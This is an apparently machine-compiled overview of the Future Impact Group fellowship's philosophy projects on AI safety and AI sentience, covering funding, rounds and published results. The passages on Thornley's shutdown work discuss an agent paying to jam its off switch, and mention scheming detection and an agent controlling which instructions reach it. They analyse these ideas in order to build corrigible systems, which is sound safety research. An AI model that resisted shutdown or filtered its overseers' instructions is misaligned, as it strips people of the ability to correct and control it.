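# The Future Impact Group fellowship and its Philosophy for Safe AI stream

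## What the Future Impact Group is and how its fellowship works

The Future Impact Group (FIG) runs a part-time, mostly online research fellowship on the safety, governance and ethics of artificial intelligence. Each fellow joins a project for about twelve weeks. The project lead, an established researcher, proposes the project, helps to choose the fellows and supervises them, while FIG recruits applicants and runs the rest of the programme. The fellowship runs in rounds, each with its own applications and projects, and FIG groups the projects in each round into streams by subject. The Philosophy for Safe AI stream covers questions from decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of mind that bear on how people should build AI systems, and perhaps on how they should treat them. Most public information about the fellowship comes from FIG and its project leads, who write to attract applicants.

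### Origins, staff and funding

Suryansh Mehta set up the Future Impact Group (FIG) in 2023. The Org's *Suryansh Mehta*, a staff directory entry, gives the month as August and mentions five academic research groups that began under the name Oxford Future Impact Group. Under that name, FIG pitched itself to "top students". Postgraduates, postdocs and professional researchers led the groups, and students and people early in their careers joined them. By autumn 2024, FIG was recruiting more widely. In a call for applications, *Future Impact Group’s Fellowship is now accepting applications!*, it invited everyone from students to mid-career professionals and promised project leads from Google DeepMind, the Global Priorities Institute (a research centre at Oxford) and several other organisations.

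Luke Dawes joined Mehta as managing director. He had taught AI governance to officials from the UN, NATO and elsewhere for BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and had served as an Australian diplomat in Tehran. Mehta studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, then took a second degree there in economics, and helped to write and edit a textbook on AI risk. Neither is an academic philosopher, so philosophy fellows depend on their project lead for expert judgement. Mehta and Dawes write in *Our Vision for FIG* that most jobs working on the world's most pressing problems are full-time, in person and in a handful of cities, and that newcomers find it hard to choose among the problems. The fellowship offers part-time remote projects so that people can try the work without moving house or leaving a job.

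Mehta's main job is now at Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants and advises donors. Longview's staff profile, *Suryansh Mehta*, describes Mehta as chief of staff of its AI grantmaking programme and lists founding FIG under prior work. Dawes, whom FIG still named as managing director in 2025, is therefore probably in day-to-day charge of FIG.

FIG is connected to Oxford mainly through people. Mehta studied there, and five of the leads on the Spring 2025 philosophy list held posts at the Global Priorities Institute. The first research groups were also named after the city. FIG does not mention a formal tie to the university in its descriptions of itself.

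FIG's best-documented grant is recorded under its old name, "Oxford Future Impact Group". The foundation Good Ventures lists $219,133 for FIG's research mentorship programme, recommended by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Longterm Wiki's grant database entry, *Future Impact Group*, dates the award to December 2024. The grant was for mentorship in "AI safety, AI policy, and other areas", under a budget line for global catastrophic risks. The record does not mention philosophy by name, and it is unclear how much of FIG's spending the grant covered.

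### The two questions behind the philosophy projects

One question is how to design and understand AI agents that stay safe. An agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Much of the work on this question is conceptual alignment research, which uses argument and formal models more than experiment to clarify the ideas behind making AI act as intended. Suppose an engineer wants an agent that never resists being switched off. Before anyone can train for that, someone has to say what preferences such an agent would have and whether it would still do useful work. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, supplies exact terms for both problems. In its Spring 2025 project list, the Future Impact Group described the aim as understanding advanced AI systems as agents and learning "to shape their intentions to match our own".

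The other question is whether AI systems could be sentient or have moral status. An AI system would be sentient if it could have experiences that feel good or bad to it. A being's moral status is the set of features that determine how others should treat it for its own sake, and a being with moral status is called a moral patient. In the same list, Patrick Butlin, one of the Oxford leads, gave the example that horses and humans differ in moral status if it is morally permissible to treat one in a way that would be wrong for the other.

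An AI system might plan, have desires or reflect on its values without being sentient, and philosophers disagree about whether such capacities alone could make it a moral patient. People who work on these problems often use the term "digital minds" for AI systems or computer simulations that have, or might have, mental states.

Questions about AI safety and AI moral status overlap in several places. For example, training an agent to accept shutdown needs a moral defence if the agent is a moral patient, and otherwise looks like a plain precaution. In Spring 2025, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at the Global Priorities Institute, offered the ethics of such training as a possible topic, and Thornley's colleague Brad Saad proposed work on how safety mechanisms and AI moral patients might interact. This overlap gives some reason to include sentience under safe AI, as FIG did in that round.

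### A round from start to finish

The spring 2025 round has the fullest public record. Each project lead posted a notice describing the project, the background an applicant needed and, in most cases, the expected output and timetable. FIG's general invitation was broad: postgraduates in several fields, people with experience in machine learning, specialists in decision theory and game theory, and "well-read generalists" with a record of good written work. The notices were much narrower, so an applicant's chances depended far more on the individual notice than on the general invitation. Thornley wanted applicants with a good understanding of both decision theory and AI safety, and expected a blog post first and perhaps a joint paper later. Butlin had in mind graduate students in philosophy who could search a literature on their own and summarise it in 8 to 15 pages. METR, a non-profit that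 evaluates the risks of AI models, was also on the philosophy list, but it sought machine-learning researchers with experience at leading AI companies and was mainly interested in filling full-time jobs.

Applications opened on 13 February and closed at the end of Saturday 8 March. People applied to particular projects. FIG accepted applications on a rolling basis, encouraged people to apply early and invited anyone who needed an extension to ask for one.

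According to the Future Impact Group's *Our Fellowship*, applicants who passed the first selection were interviewed by FIG and the project lead in late March and received decisions in April. Successful applicants then joined an online platform, met their teams and started work the same month. FIG had not yet announced the start date when it published the timetable, but a twelve-week fellowship starting in April would have ended between late June and late July.

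Some projects did not follow this calendar. A team at the Oxford Martin School, another Oxford research centre, expected its policy project on open-source AI to begin at the end of February, before applications closed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project planned to take three to six months to publish a report on how the US government should respond to advanced AI, and told applicants that work on its subquestions might finish sooner.

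The amount of supervision during a project depended on its lead. Saad tentatively planned weekly group meetings where members would report progress and get feedback. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, offered mostly written feedback about once a fortnight, with meetings where they would help. Lucius Caviola, who studies public attitudes to digital minds, wanted fellows ready to work "with minimal guidance".

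FIG also runs a common programme for fellows, with coworking sessions, career guidance, guest speakers and research sprints (short bursts of concentrated work). It helps when a project runs into trouble, and it holds events at the start and end of each round where fellows can meet people in the field. Although the fellowship is remote-first, FIG held an in-person Research Residency in spring 2024, where Mehta presented research and Thornley was in the audience.

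FIG does not require a particular product at the end of the twelve weeks. Project leads proposed outputs including blog posts, literature summaries, experiment plans and conference papers. Butlin suggested that fellows might continue in the second half of 2025 if the work went well. Chi Nguyen, an independent researcher planning to train AI systems to reason about decision theory, warned that the team might publish only a limited amount, partly because the work could also make AI systems more capable in general. That is a serious restriction for a fellow who needs a writing sample for a doctoral application, and it appeared in the project notice, not in FIG's general terms.

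### Hours, pay and competition

FIG asked Spring 2025 fellows for 5 to 10 hours a week, or 60 to 120 hours over twelve weeks. That is equivalent to one and a half to three 40-hour weeks, which is little time to master a literature and add to it. This may explain why so many leads aimed first at a blog post or a summary. Nguyen and colleagues said that a similar earlier project had taken several months. They also asked applicants new to their area of decision theory to do 15 hours of preparatory reading, a quarter of the minimum hours for the whole fellowship.

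Later rounds required more time. *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship*, a notice on an opportunities board for the effective altruism community, gives a deadline of 19 October 2025 and a commitment of at least 8 hours a week, or at least 96 hours in total. Individual projects in any round can require much more than the general minimum. In Spring 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, asked for at least 15 hours a week, or at least 180 over twelve weeks, for technical work that it listed under philosophy.

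Pay varies by project too, and the clear offers are on the policy side. For Spring 2025, the Future Impact Group advertised a project writing policy memos for Google DeepMind, which would pay the fellows itself and required them to have full working rights where they lived. Another project, writing memos for Longview's donors under Mehta, paid £30 to £50 an hour, but only as work arose. Fellows who had enough work to fill 5 to 10 hours a week would earn between £1,800 and £6,000 over twelve weeks. A third policy project "may be funded", according to its notice. On the philosophy side, METR mentioned competitive salaries, but only for its full-time posts. Philosophy applicants could not count on a stipend unless their lead offered one.

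FIG's announcements for these rounds do not mention an application or participation fee, cohort size or acceptance rate. One informal figure puts the acceptance rate below 2 per cent, after fairly easy entry in 2023. The numbers of applicants and places are not available to support this figure, so it is only a rough sign of how hard the fellowship has become to enter, and it does not show whether philosophy or policy projects are more competitive.

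### How the streams changed

FIG began with few restrictions on subject. Mehta and Dawes describe early work "ranging from digital minds to global health", so AI sentience was an early topic. By autumn 2024, FIG's call covered only two broad fields, AI policy and philosophy. The philosophical topics included corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down), digital sentience, the risk of suffering on a vast scale, and ideological fanaticism.

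In Spring 2025, FIG had two streams, AI Policy and Philosophy for Safe AI. The philosophy stream had two focus areas. Philosophical Fundamentals of AI Safety covered decision theory, large-scale strategy for AI and machine-learning experiments that start from conceptual questions. AI Sentience covered surveys of expert opinion, literature reviews and work applying ideas from the philosophy of mind to models of consciousness that might include artificial agents.

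By Winter 2025, AI sentience had its own stream. The grants and fellowships site andpurpose.world lists three streams for that round: AI Policy, Philosophy for Safe AI, and AI Sentience, the last with projects in ethics, welfare and foundational research. The notice on the effective altruism board lists the same three. Both sources are second-hand, and an AI system generated the text of the board's notice, but they agree on the division. Philosophy for Safe AI kept technical safety and philosophical foundations, while the projects on AI consciousness were under AI Sentience.

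The record for 2026 is less complete. *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio*, another notice on the same board, advertised a special round with Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. The deadline was 13 February 2026. Fellows were to work roughly 10 or more hours a week for twelve weeks. The three projects concerned insurance and liability for AI, the concentration of power through AI, and military AI, and Bengio was to co-author the resulting reports. None of the projects was in philosophy. Applicants whose skills did not fit could register their interest in later rounds.

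FIG also continued its work on sentience. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, an early 2026 newsletter on digital minds, lists FIG as one of three organisations then running fellowships or mentoring programmes on digital sentience. In June, *Longview Digital Minds Career Development Fellowships 2026 (Stipend available)* (Ogar, 2026) named FIG as Longview's partner in a separate scheme for people building careers in the subject. There is less public evidence of new projects on the philosophy of AI safety in 2026, and the Spring 2025 list remains the most detailed guide to what FIG has offered philosophers in that area.

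## Projects on the philosophy of AI safety, and what they produced

In FIG's Spring 2025 round, some leads of alignment projects gave fellows an open question and expected them to decide how to answer it. Others had already worked out the theory and needed someone to run experiments or review the literature.

Mehta organised an earlier version of the stream for Oxford researchers. An undated page for Oxford Philosophy for Safe AI describes teams of two to five people who met weekly. Most members were to have their own small project instead of assisting with the lead's research. Elliott Thornley was already one of the leads.

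### Thornley's constructive decision theory

In constructive decision theory, Thornley starts from the behaviour people want in an artificial agent and asks which beliefs and preferences would produce it, reversing the usual question. Thornley offered seven sample topics in the Future Impact Group's Spring 2025 list, and fellows were to pick one and write up their findings.

One topic was whether developers could keep agents under control by making them impatient. Suppose an agent halves the value of a reward for every day it has to wait. A reward of 100 units ten days away is then worth about 0.1 units today, so the agent has almost no reason to work now on a plan to seize power later. The same impatience would make it neglect any useful work whose reward is ten days away.

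Another topic was the difference between reward functions and utility functions. A reward function scores an agent's behaviour during training, while a utility function represents what the trained agent prefers, and the two can differ. Thornley also suggested work on controlling an agent's credences (its degrees of belief), on detecting scheming, where an agent hides its real aims, and on whether corrigibility is a better target than full alignment. The most technical topic was "managing the news", decision theorists' term for choosing an act because it would be evidence that the world is good, even if the act does nothing to improve it. For instance, an agent built to accept correction might try to control which instructions reach it.

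Thornley's own proposal for the shutdown problem is a finished example of this kind of work. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a complete course of events for the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. For example, a coin-collecting agent trained this way would prefer 20 coins to 19 if shutdown came after two days in both cases, but it would have no preference between 10 coins with shutdown after one day and 20 coins with shutdown after two.

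The agent must treat trajectories of different lengths as incomparable, rather than being indifferent between them, so adding a coin to one of them does not create a preference. If the agent were indifferent between 10 coins over one day and 20 over two, and also between those 20 coins and 9 coins over one day, consistency would make it indifferent between 10 coins and 9 coins over one day, but it prefers the 10.

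Real agents rarely know when someone will shut them down, so they choose between gambles over trajectories. Thornley proves that the same-length condition and some others imply a rule for gambles called Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different trajectory lengths. The table below applies the rule to the coin collector, which can pay one coin to jam its off switch. Jamming raises its chance of running for a second day from 50 to 90 per cent. The last column gives both lengths the same fixed weight.

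| Choice | Total coins if shut down after day one | Total coins if shut down after day two | Ordinary expected coins | Coins at fixed equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Pay one coin to jam it | 9 | 19 | 18 | 14 |

An ordinary maximiser jams the switch because a longer run brings in more coins. The neutral agent doesn't, because jamming costs one coin whether the run is short or long, and the only benefit is a change in probabilities that the agent ignores. Other fixed weights would give the same result.

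Thornley argues that an agent with no interest in how long it runs can still be useful, since it will still prepare for tomorrow. Suppose that on day one the coin collector can spend two coins on a tool that raises its two-day total to 30. With the tool, its possible totals are 8 and 30, which average 19 at equal weights, compared with 15 without it, so it buys the tool. It will spend coins to do better within a given length of run, but not to change the odds of shutdown.

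If the tool also disconnected the off switch as a side effect, the agent would still buy it, because the rule removes only one motive for disabling the switch, the wish to keep running. Developers would need to give the agent another reason to leave the switch connected. They could do so within the proposal by having it prefer, among trajectories of the same length, those in which the switch works. Only experiments can show whether training can reliably produce such preferences.

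The proposal comes from Thornley's own research programme, not from a fellowship. The Global Priorities Institute published it as a working paper with Thornley as sole author. A FIG fellow would have worked on a related question.

### Hammond's projects on cooperation

Lewis Hammond, co-director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, offered four projects about agents that interact with one another. The foundation works on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people.

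The first concerned the difference between a threat and an offer, for which Hammond said there was no formal theory. Suppose a shopkeeper expects to earn £50 this week. A stranger demands £10 and will otherwise do £30 of damage, so the shopkeeper ends up with £40 by paying and £20 by refusing. If instead a supplier offers, for £10, stock that will bring in £30, the shopkeeper ends up with £70 by paying and £50 by refusing. Paying is better by £20 in both cases, so that gap doesn't distinguish the threat from the offer. The two differ because refusing the stranger leaves the shopkeeper with less than the £50 they would have had without the proposal, while refusing the supplier still leaves them with £50.

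The choice of baseline is open to dispute. A lifeguard who demands money before saving a swimmer is making an offer compared with an empty beach, but a threat compared with a lifeguard who does the job. An AI agent that negotiates for someone has to decide which demands count as threats, because giving in to threats invites more of them, and mistaking offers for threats means missing good deals.

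Hammond's theory used causal games, which combine a game with a diagram of which choices and events influence which others. These models can represent what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which a baseline requires. According to the Future Impact Group's list, Hammond had largely finished the theory with Jesse Clifton and Allan Dafoe. The fellow was to test it in experiments with language models or with several agents learning by trial and error. Hammond required experience with such experiments and some game theory, and considered philosophy useful but not essential.

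The project on cooperative intelligence suited philosophers better. Hammond wanted a formal definition of an agent's ability to work well with others, modelled on the definition of universal intelligence by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter score an agent π by adding up its performance across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simpler environments count for more. The formula does not separate the environment from the other agents in it, but cooperation depends on who those agents are. An agent that does well with generous partners may do badly with suspicious ones.

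Hammond already had a definition, and the fellow was to survey earlier ones from game theory, psychology, evolutionary theory and other fields, show how they related to it, and become one of the report's main authors. The survey was large for someone working 5 to 10 hours a week, but the project came with the clearest promise of authorship on the alignment list.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, published in December 2025, presents a similar idea. It also starts from Legg and Hutter, and adds that a cooperatively intelligent agent must achieve its goals with a wide range of co-players as well as in a wide range of environments. To measure this, the researchers use only settings where an agent does well if and only if it takes the available chances for mutual gain. There is no sign that the work came out of the fellowship.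 Neither the cooperative intelligence project nor the one on threats and offers appears to have led to a public paper or post.

Hammond's third project was to work out which cooperative skills are safe to improve. An agent that understands what others want can use that knowledge to find a fair compromise or to extort them. The ability to send non-binding messages looks safer, since the other side can always ignore them. The fellow was to formalise this contrast as conditions for how easily people or agents could misuse a skill, then apply them to different skills. Hammond did not know whether the result would suit a paper and warned that the work would be "slow and unenjoyable" for anyone without a taste for abstract modelling. The fourth project, on inequality between people with different AI agents, did lead to a paper.

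### Teaching AI systems to judge philosophical arguments

Chi Nguyen planned a project with Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, both at FOCAL, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted AI systems to reason well about decision theory, especially Newcomb-like problems.

In Newcomb's problem, a very accurate predictor puts £1,000 in a clear box and either £1 million or nothing in an opaque one. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one, which contains the £1 million only if the predictor expected the player to take it alone. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, players who take one box win £990,000 on average, and those who take both win £11,000. Evidential decision theorists therefore recommend taking one box. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both, because they reason that the money is already in place and the second box adds £1,000 whatever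 the opaque one contains.

AI systems could face such situations more often than people do, because two copies of one model can predict each other's choices without communicating. Researchers call these interactions acausal because neither side's choice causes the other's. Nguyen and colleagues considered training systems to follow a favoured decision theory, but chose to train them to reason about the theories instead. This approach doesn't depend on the researchers being right about which theory is best, and the systems might help them find out.

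The team planned to start by building a dataset of critiques of philosophical arguments. Most of the critiques would contain deliberate flaws, a few would be good, and each would be labelled accordingly. The label might also identify the kind of flaw, such as an invalid step or a bad assumption. The team would then train a model to sort good critiques from bad and might later use it to train a second model to write critiques. Fellows could write and assess arguments or help with the code. Applicants needed either coding experience with language models or expertise in a demanding area of philosophy.

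Labelling the critiques is the difficult part. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades, so nobody can label a critique "good" just because it supports the right answer. Planting flaws partly solves this, because an invalid step is a mistake whichever theory is true. But the labels for good critiques still depend on expert judgement. A model might also learn to recognise the style of planted mistakes and miss the subtler ones that philosophers make by accident. A fellow with a strong background in philosophy could help most by writing flawed critiques that look convincing.

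Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, asked what researchers mean by "values" when they talk about aligning AI with human values. The word could refer to the preferences people show in their choices or to what they endorse on reflection. If someone gambles every night and wishes they could stop, a system trained on their choices would help them gamble, while one trained on their reflective judgements would help them stop. Kasirzadeh wanted collaborators who were skilled philosophers and could work independently, ideally doctoral students, and thought the project could lead to a definitive paper.

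Two entries on the list required little or no philosophy. The Center for AI Safety offered a place in its regular technical research, rather than a specific project, to people who had taken several deep learning courses and co-authored a conference paper. METR wanted researchers who could build tests of how well AI systems do AI research. These tests would help determine when a system's abilities called for protective measures, such as security strong enough to withstand attacks by states. Philosophers without technical training therefore had fewer openings than the length of the list suggested.

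### "Agentic Inequality", from call to paper

Iason Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, co-led Hammond's fourth project. In the call, they observed that people who delegate decisions to AI agents may gain or lose depending on how strong their agents are or how many they can use. People with better agents might out-negotiate or exploit everyone else, leading to a world in which "might makes right". Hammond and Gabriel described the project as relatively under-specified and best suited to people with research experience. They hoped for a paper and a blog post.

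Sharp, Bilgin, Gabriel and Hammond published *Agentic Inequality* on 21 October 2025, about six months after the round began. They thank FIG and the Cooperative AI Foundation in the paper for supporting the work.

Omer Bilgin completed the FIG fellowship and co-authored this research under supervision from experts at Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to The Future Society's staff profile, *Omer Bilgin*. Bilgin has a first degree in philosophy and a master's in practical ethics, so the project brought a philosopher into work on AI governance, though Bilgin also completed two other fellowships.

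It is less clear whether the lead author, Matthew Sharp, joined as a fellow or as an outside collaborator. Sharp has a doctorate in economic geography and advises governments and companies on AI. His Access Partnership profile, *Dr Matthew Sharp*, mentions a fellowship at GovAI but none at FIG, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Matthew Sharp* does not mention FIG either.

The authors turned the call's "strength or number" into a framework with three dimensions:

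- **Availability** is whether a person or organisation can use an agent at all. Access to a chatbot is not enough, because a working agent also needs software and connections that take expertise to set up.
- **Quality** covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. The best disposition depends on the task: aggression may help an agent to negotiate a deal and hurt it in customer service.
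- **Quantity** is how many agents someone can run at once. A large group could, for example, carry out millions of drug simulations in parallel.

Advantages on the three dimensions can compound, so a company with many good agents may be far ahead of a person with a single weak agent. Even with identical agents, some users would get more out of them than others.

Sharp and colleagues argue that this inequality differs from earlier digital divides for two reasons. First, a spreadsheet makes its user more productive, but the user still has to do the work, whereas an agent can pursue a goal alone and its owner can run many copies of it. Second, agents compete directly with each other. If a company's agent negotiates with a customer's, the result may depend on which is more capable, and the authors cite studies in which stronger agents consistently won better deals from weaker ones.

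They also give the opposite possibility more space than the call did. Cheap agents could compare prices, fill in benefits forms and give small firms abilities that once required a large staff. Some studies of earlier AI tools found that less experienced workers gained the most. The authors note that this may not hold for agents, because the earlier tools helped people do a task, while an agent may do the whole task itself. Falling costs could give most people an agent that is good enough for everyday purposes, even while the best agents remain expensive. But such an agent may not help much in a negotiation, where the outcome also depends on the other side's agent.

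The paper leaves open which distribution of agents would be fair. Societies already accept that rich people can hire better lawyers, and it is unclear whether agents call for a stricter standard. The paper discusses universal basic agency, which would entitle every citizen to an agent of adequate quality. This idea draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society must fairly distribute the goods people need for almost any plan of life. The paper also covers problems with the obvious remedies. A cap on the power of agents could hold back innovation, and a single public provider could lock its users in.

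The paper mainly organises its subject and contains no new measurements. The authors list better data as the first priority for further work, suggesting that researchers compare free and premium agents on the same tasks and track agent use by income. Sharp's personal page, *Selected Things I'm Working On*, lists the paper as resubmitted to the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the authors posted a revised version on 28 August 2026. Its references include 2026 studies of whether groups of agents outperform a single strong one, and the quantity dimension partly depends on the answer.

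Other researchers have begun to use the framework. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by usage, uses all three dimensions to describe gaps between countries. It argues that a few rich countries hold most of the advanced chips while others must rent them, and that access to agents will be similarly uneven unless new taxes spread the benefits.

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that people should be free to send AI agents to any website they are entitled to use themselves. Many websites now block such agents. They consider the objection that this freedom could lead to agentic inequality, because people with weak agents may lose out when agents bargain with each other. They accept that this is a real concern with no easy solution, but reply that it may be no worse than existing inequalities, and that agents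 could reduce one of these, the power of large platforms over their users.

The 2026 paper cites the FIG-supported "Agentic Inequality" among its sources for early evidence that weaker agents lose negotiations, although Sharp and colleagues ran no negotiations and relied on earlier studies for that point. Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar, two of the 2026 paper's authors, gave feedback on "Agentic Inequality", so the citation is weaker evidence of its reach than one from researchers unconnected to it would be.

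## Projects on AI sentience and moral status, and what they produced

FIG's Spring 2025 list had six project leads under AI Sentience. They offered fellows work on literature reviews, philosophical arguments, probability models, experiment design and surveys. The clearest published result comes from an experiment that a fellow ran with two researchers at Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, to test whether language models have coherent preferences.

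### Reading and arguing about moral status

Patrick Butlin's project was a literature summary on agency. Fellows were to find out what philosophers have written about how desires, emotions, planning and reflection on one's own values affect a being's moral status. The literature was too large to cover in twelve weeks, so they had to choose the most promising parts. Butlin would use the summary in his own research, and exceptional work could become a joint paper.

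Brad Saad offered similar projects, in which a fellow would work out what a field outside AI implies for AI moral patients. A fellow who preferred building things could make a web page where people enter their own estimates of a risk and see the total, or a dashboard of what companies and governments have said about the treatment of such systems.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, gave the most detailed timetable in the Future Impact Group's list of projects. Fellows would read in the first month, outline a paper in the second and start writing in the third. They would finish it after the fellowship, alone or with Dung. Suggested topics included how to measure what makes an AI system better or worse off, and how anyone could know whether its life was worth living.

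Andreas Mogensen, then at the Global Priorities Institute, wanted academics and doctoral students as possible co-authors. Mogensen started from the idea that agency, consciousness, emotion, and pleasure and pain seem to occur together in animals but might occur separately in AI systems, in which case philosophers would have to say which of them matters morally. Another topic was whether a system without a body could have emotions, since many psychologists think emotions depend on bodily states such as a racing heart.

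### Whether moral status requires consciousness

Consciousness is broader than sentience because it includes any kind of subjective experience. On one common view, nothing can matter for its own sake unless it is conscious. Someone who smashes a thermostat may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the thermostat, because nothing is good or bad for it. An AI agent that pursued goals without experiencing anything could not be wronged either, however sophisticated its plans.

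Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, defends a pluralist theory with two separate grounds for moral standing. One is being a welfare subject, which means having a life that can go well or badly for oneself. The other is autonomy, roughly the capacity to govern oneself by one's own values. Mogensen argues that a being could be autonomous without being a welfare subject and would still have moral standing.

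If doctors operate on a patient who has refused, they wrong the patient even if the operation makes the patient's life better. Respecting people's choices therefore involves more than promoting their welfare. If autonomy matters in its own right, an AI system that reflects on its values and plans accordingly might have a claim against interference even if it feels nothing.

Defenders of the consciousness requirement can reply that the patient is conscious. Perhaps choices deserve respect only when they belong to someone who experiences the life they are choosing. Companies are another difficulty for the autonomy view. A company has goals, deliberates and revises its policies, but few people think that dissolving one wrongs the company itself. Dung's topics for fellows included the worry that arguments for counting AI systems as moral patients may also apply to companies. A defender of autonomy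 could require something that companies lack, such as a single point of view, but would then have to explain what that is without appealing to consciousness.

Mogensen acknowledges plausible views on which only a conscious being can be autonomous. If one of them is right, autonomy never gives an unconscious system moral standing, and the two sides agree about every real case. Mogensen mainly asks philosophers to examine this link between autonomy and consciousness, which they have neglected. For now the consciousness view is better supported, because almost everyone agrees that suffering matters, while there is no uncontroversial example of an autonomous being without consciousness.

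People who must act before philosophers settle the dispute can take both possibilities into account. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that some AI systems may realistically become conscious, robustly agentic or both in the near future, and that AI companies already have responsibilities as a result. Butlin co-wrote the paper.

In the reading guide *Digital Minds*, Parrack summarises a 2025 proposal by Dorsch and colleagues, who reject both starting points. They base entitlement to care on precarity, meaning that a being depends on constant exchange with its environment to rebuild its unstable parts. A bacterium seems to meet that standard more easily than a chatbot.

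### The Digital Consciousness Model

Derek Shiller's project at Rethink Priorities dealt only with consciousness. Fellows were to compare the cognitive capacities of AI systems, humans and animals, study faculties such as attention and learning, and design tests for them. This work would contribute to a model that estimates how likely a given system is to be conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version.

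The model starts with 206 indicators, which are observable or nearly observable properties such as whether a system consists mainly of carbon compounds and how well it solves unfamiliar visual puzzles. Experts estimate how likely the system is to have each indicator. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, including intelligence, self-modelling and similarity to living things.

The features in turn count for or against consciousness according to 13 "stances". Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which treats a central store that broadcasts information to specialised parts of the system as evidence of consciousness. Others are looser, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person.

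Each stance rates its relevant features in two ways. Support is how much more common a feature is among conscious systems than among unconscious ones:

support = P(feature | conscious) ÷ P(feature | not conscious)

Demandingness is how rare the feature is among unconscious systems. Together, the two ratings determine how much the feature's presence or absence changes the odds that a system is conscious.

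Every system starts with a probability of one in six, or odds of 1 to 5. If a feature has strong support and is strongly demanding, its presence multiplies the odds by about 6.7 and its absence multiplies them by about 0.3. That feature alone would raise the probability from 17 to 57 per cent or lower it to 6 per cent. If a feature has equally strong support but most unconscious systems also have it, its presence multiplies the odds by only 1.1 and its absence multiplies them by 0.14, so the probability rises to 18 per cent or falls to 3 per cent.

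The researchers run the model hundreds of times, drawing the indicators at random to match the experts' estimates. They then average the results across the stances, giving more weight to stances that a panel of 13 consciousness experts found more plausible. The table shows the results for four kinds of system, including ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that followed fixed scripts.

| System | Weighted result across stances | Range between individual stances |
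|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 60% to 96% |
| Chickens | 49% | 20% to 82% |
| Language models of 2024 | 8% | 2% to 57% |
| ELIZA | 0.6% | no higher than 3% |

Shiller and colleagues warn against reading the table's figures as the actual chance that each system is conscious. They chose the starting probability of one in six partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. The evidence on language models multiplies the odds by about 0.43, so someone who started at 50 per cent would end up at roughly 30 per cent, rather than the 8 per cent that results from starting at one in six. The four systems ranked in the same order at every shared starting probability the researchers tried. The result for humans looks low partly because the model leaves out people's direct knowledge of their own experience.

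The average for language models also combines very different results. They got 57 per cent under the stance based on complex thinking, but 2 per cent under the one based on resemblance to living organisms. Chickens did best on the biological stance and on one that emphasises control of a body. For a reader who is confident in one of these stances, the result under that stance is therefore the relevant figure, rather than the average.

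The data are limited. Sixteen experts assessed language models, and only six of them answered every question. Two experts assessed chickens, and the researchers supplied the answers for humans and ELIZA. Some indicators depend on interpretation, since experts who disagree about what a preference is may disagree about whether a language model has one. Related abilities tend to occur together, so counting each as separate evidence can overstate the total.

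The results cover AI models from 2024 and exclude the reasoning models that followed, so they are a poor guide to current systems. In August 2026 *The Economist* published an assessment using the same model and indicators, with newer data and an added calibration step. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) offers another probabilistic method. Arvo Muñoz Morán also worked on the Digital Consciousness Model. The new method sorts theories of consciousness by the level at which they say it arises, from outward behaviour and computation up to the whole organism and its environment, then combines confidence in the theories with evidence about the system.

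Shiller and colleagues thank Luhan Mikaelson, a FIG fellow, for discussion and feedback on the Digital Consciousness Model, but do not identify any of its six authors as a fellow. FIG's documented contribution to the model is therefore small, although fellows may have done uncredited background work.

### Experiments on AI preferences

Butlin's other project asked fellows to plan experiments on the preferences of existing AI systems. The experiments could test whether a system has stable preferences, or how training and context change what it prefers. These had to be experiments that a small team could run on a limited budget. The best plans might attract funding, and fellows could begin an experiment during the twelve weeks.

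Mikaelson ran an experiment of this kind with the non-profit Rethink Priorities. Its AI Cognition Initiative reports that it has supervised FIG fellows working on introspection, preferences and personality in AI systems. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), the study of preferences, is the only item in the Initiative's *Research Publications* labelled "FIG Project".

The researchers told eight language models to maximise their points in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The researchers varied the strength of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and ran the game 50 times at each level.

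A model that cares about a penalty should consistently give up the extra point once the penalty is severe enough. In an earlier experiment, Keeling and colleagues threatened models with "pain" and offered them "pleasure". Mikaelson and colleagues used concrete outcomes instead, because a model may simply react to the words. Some models in the earlier experiment treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely".

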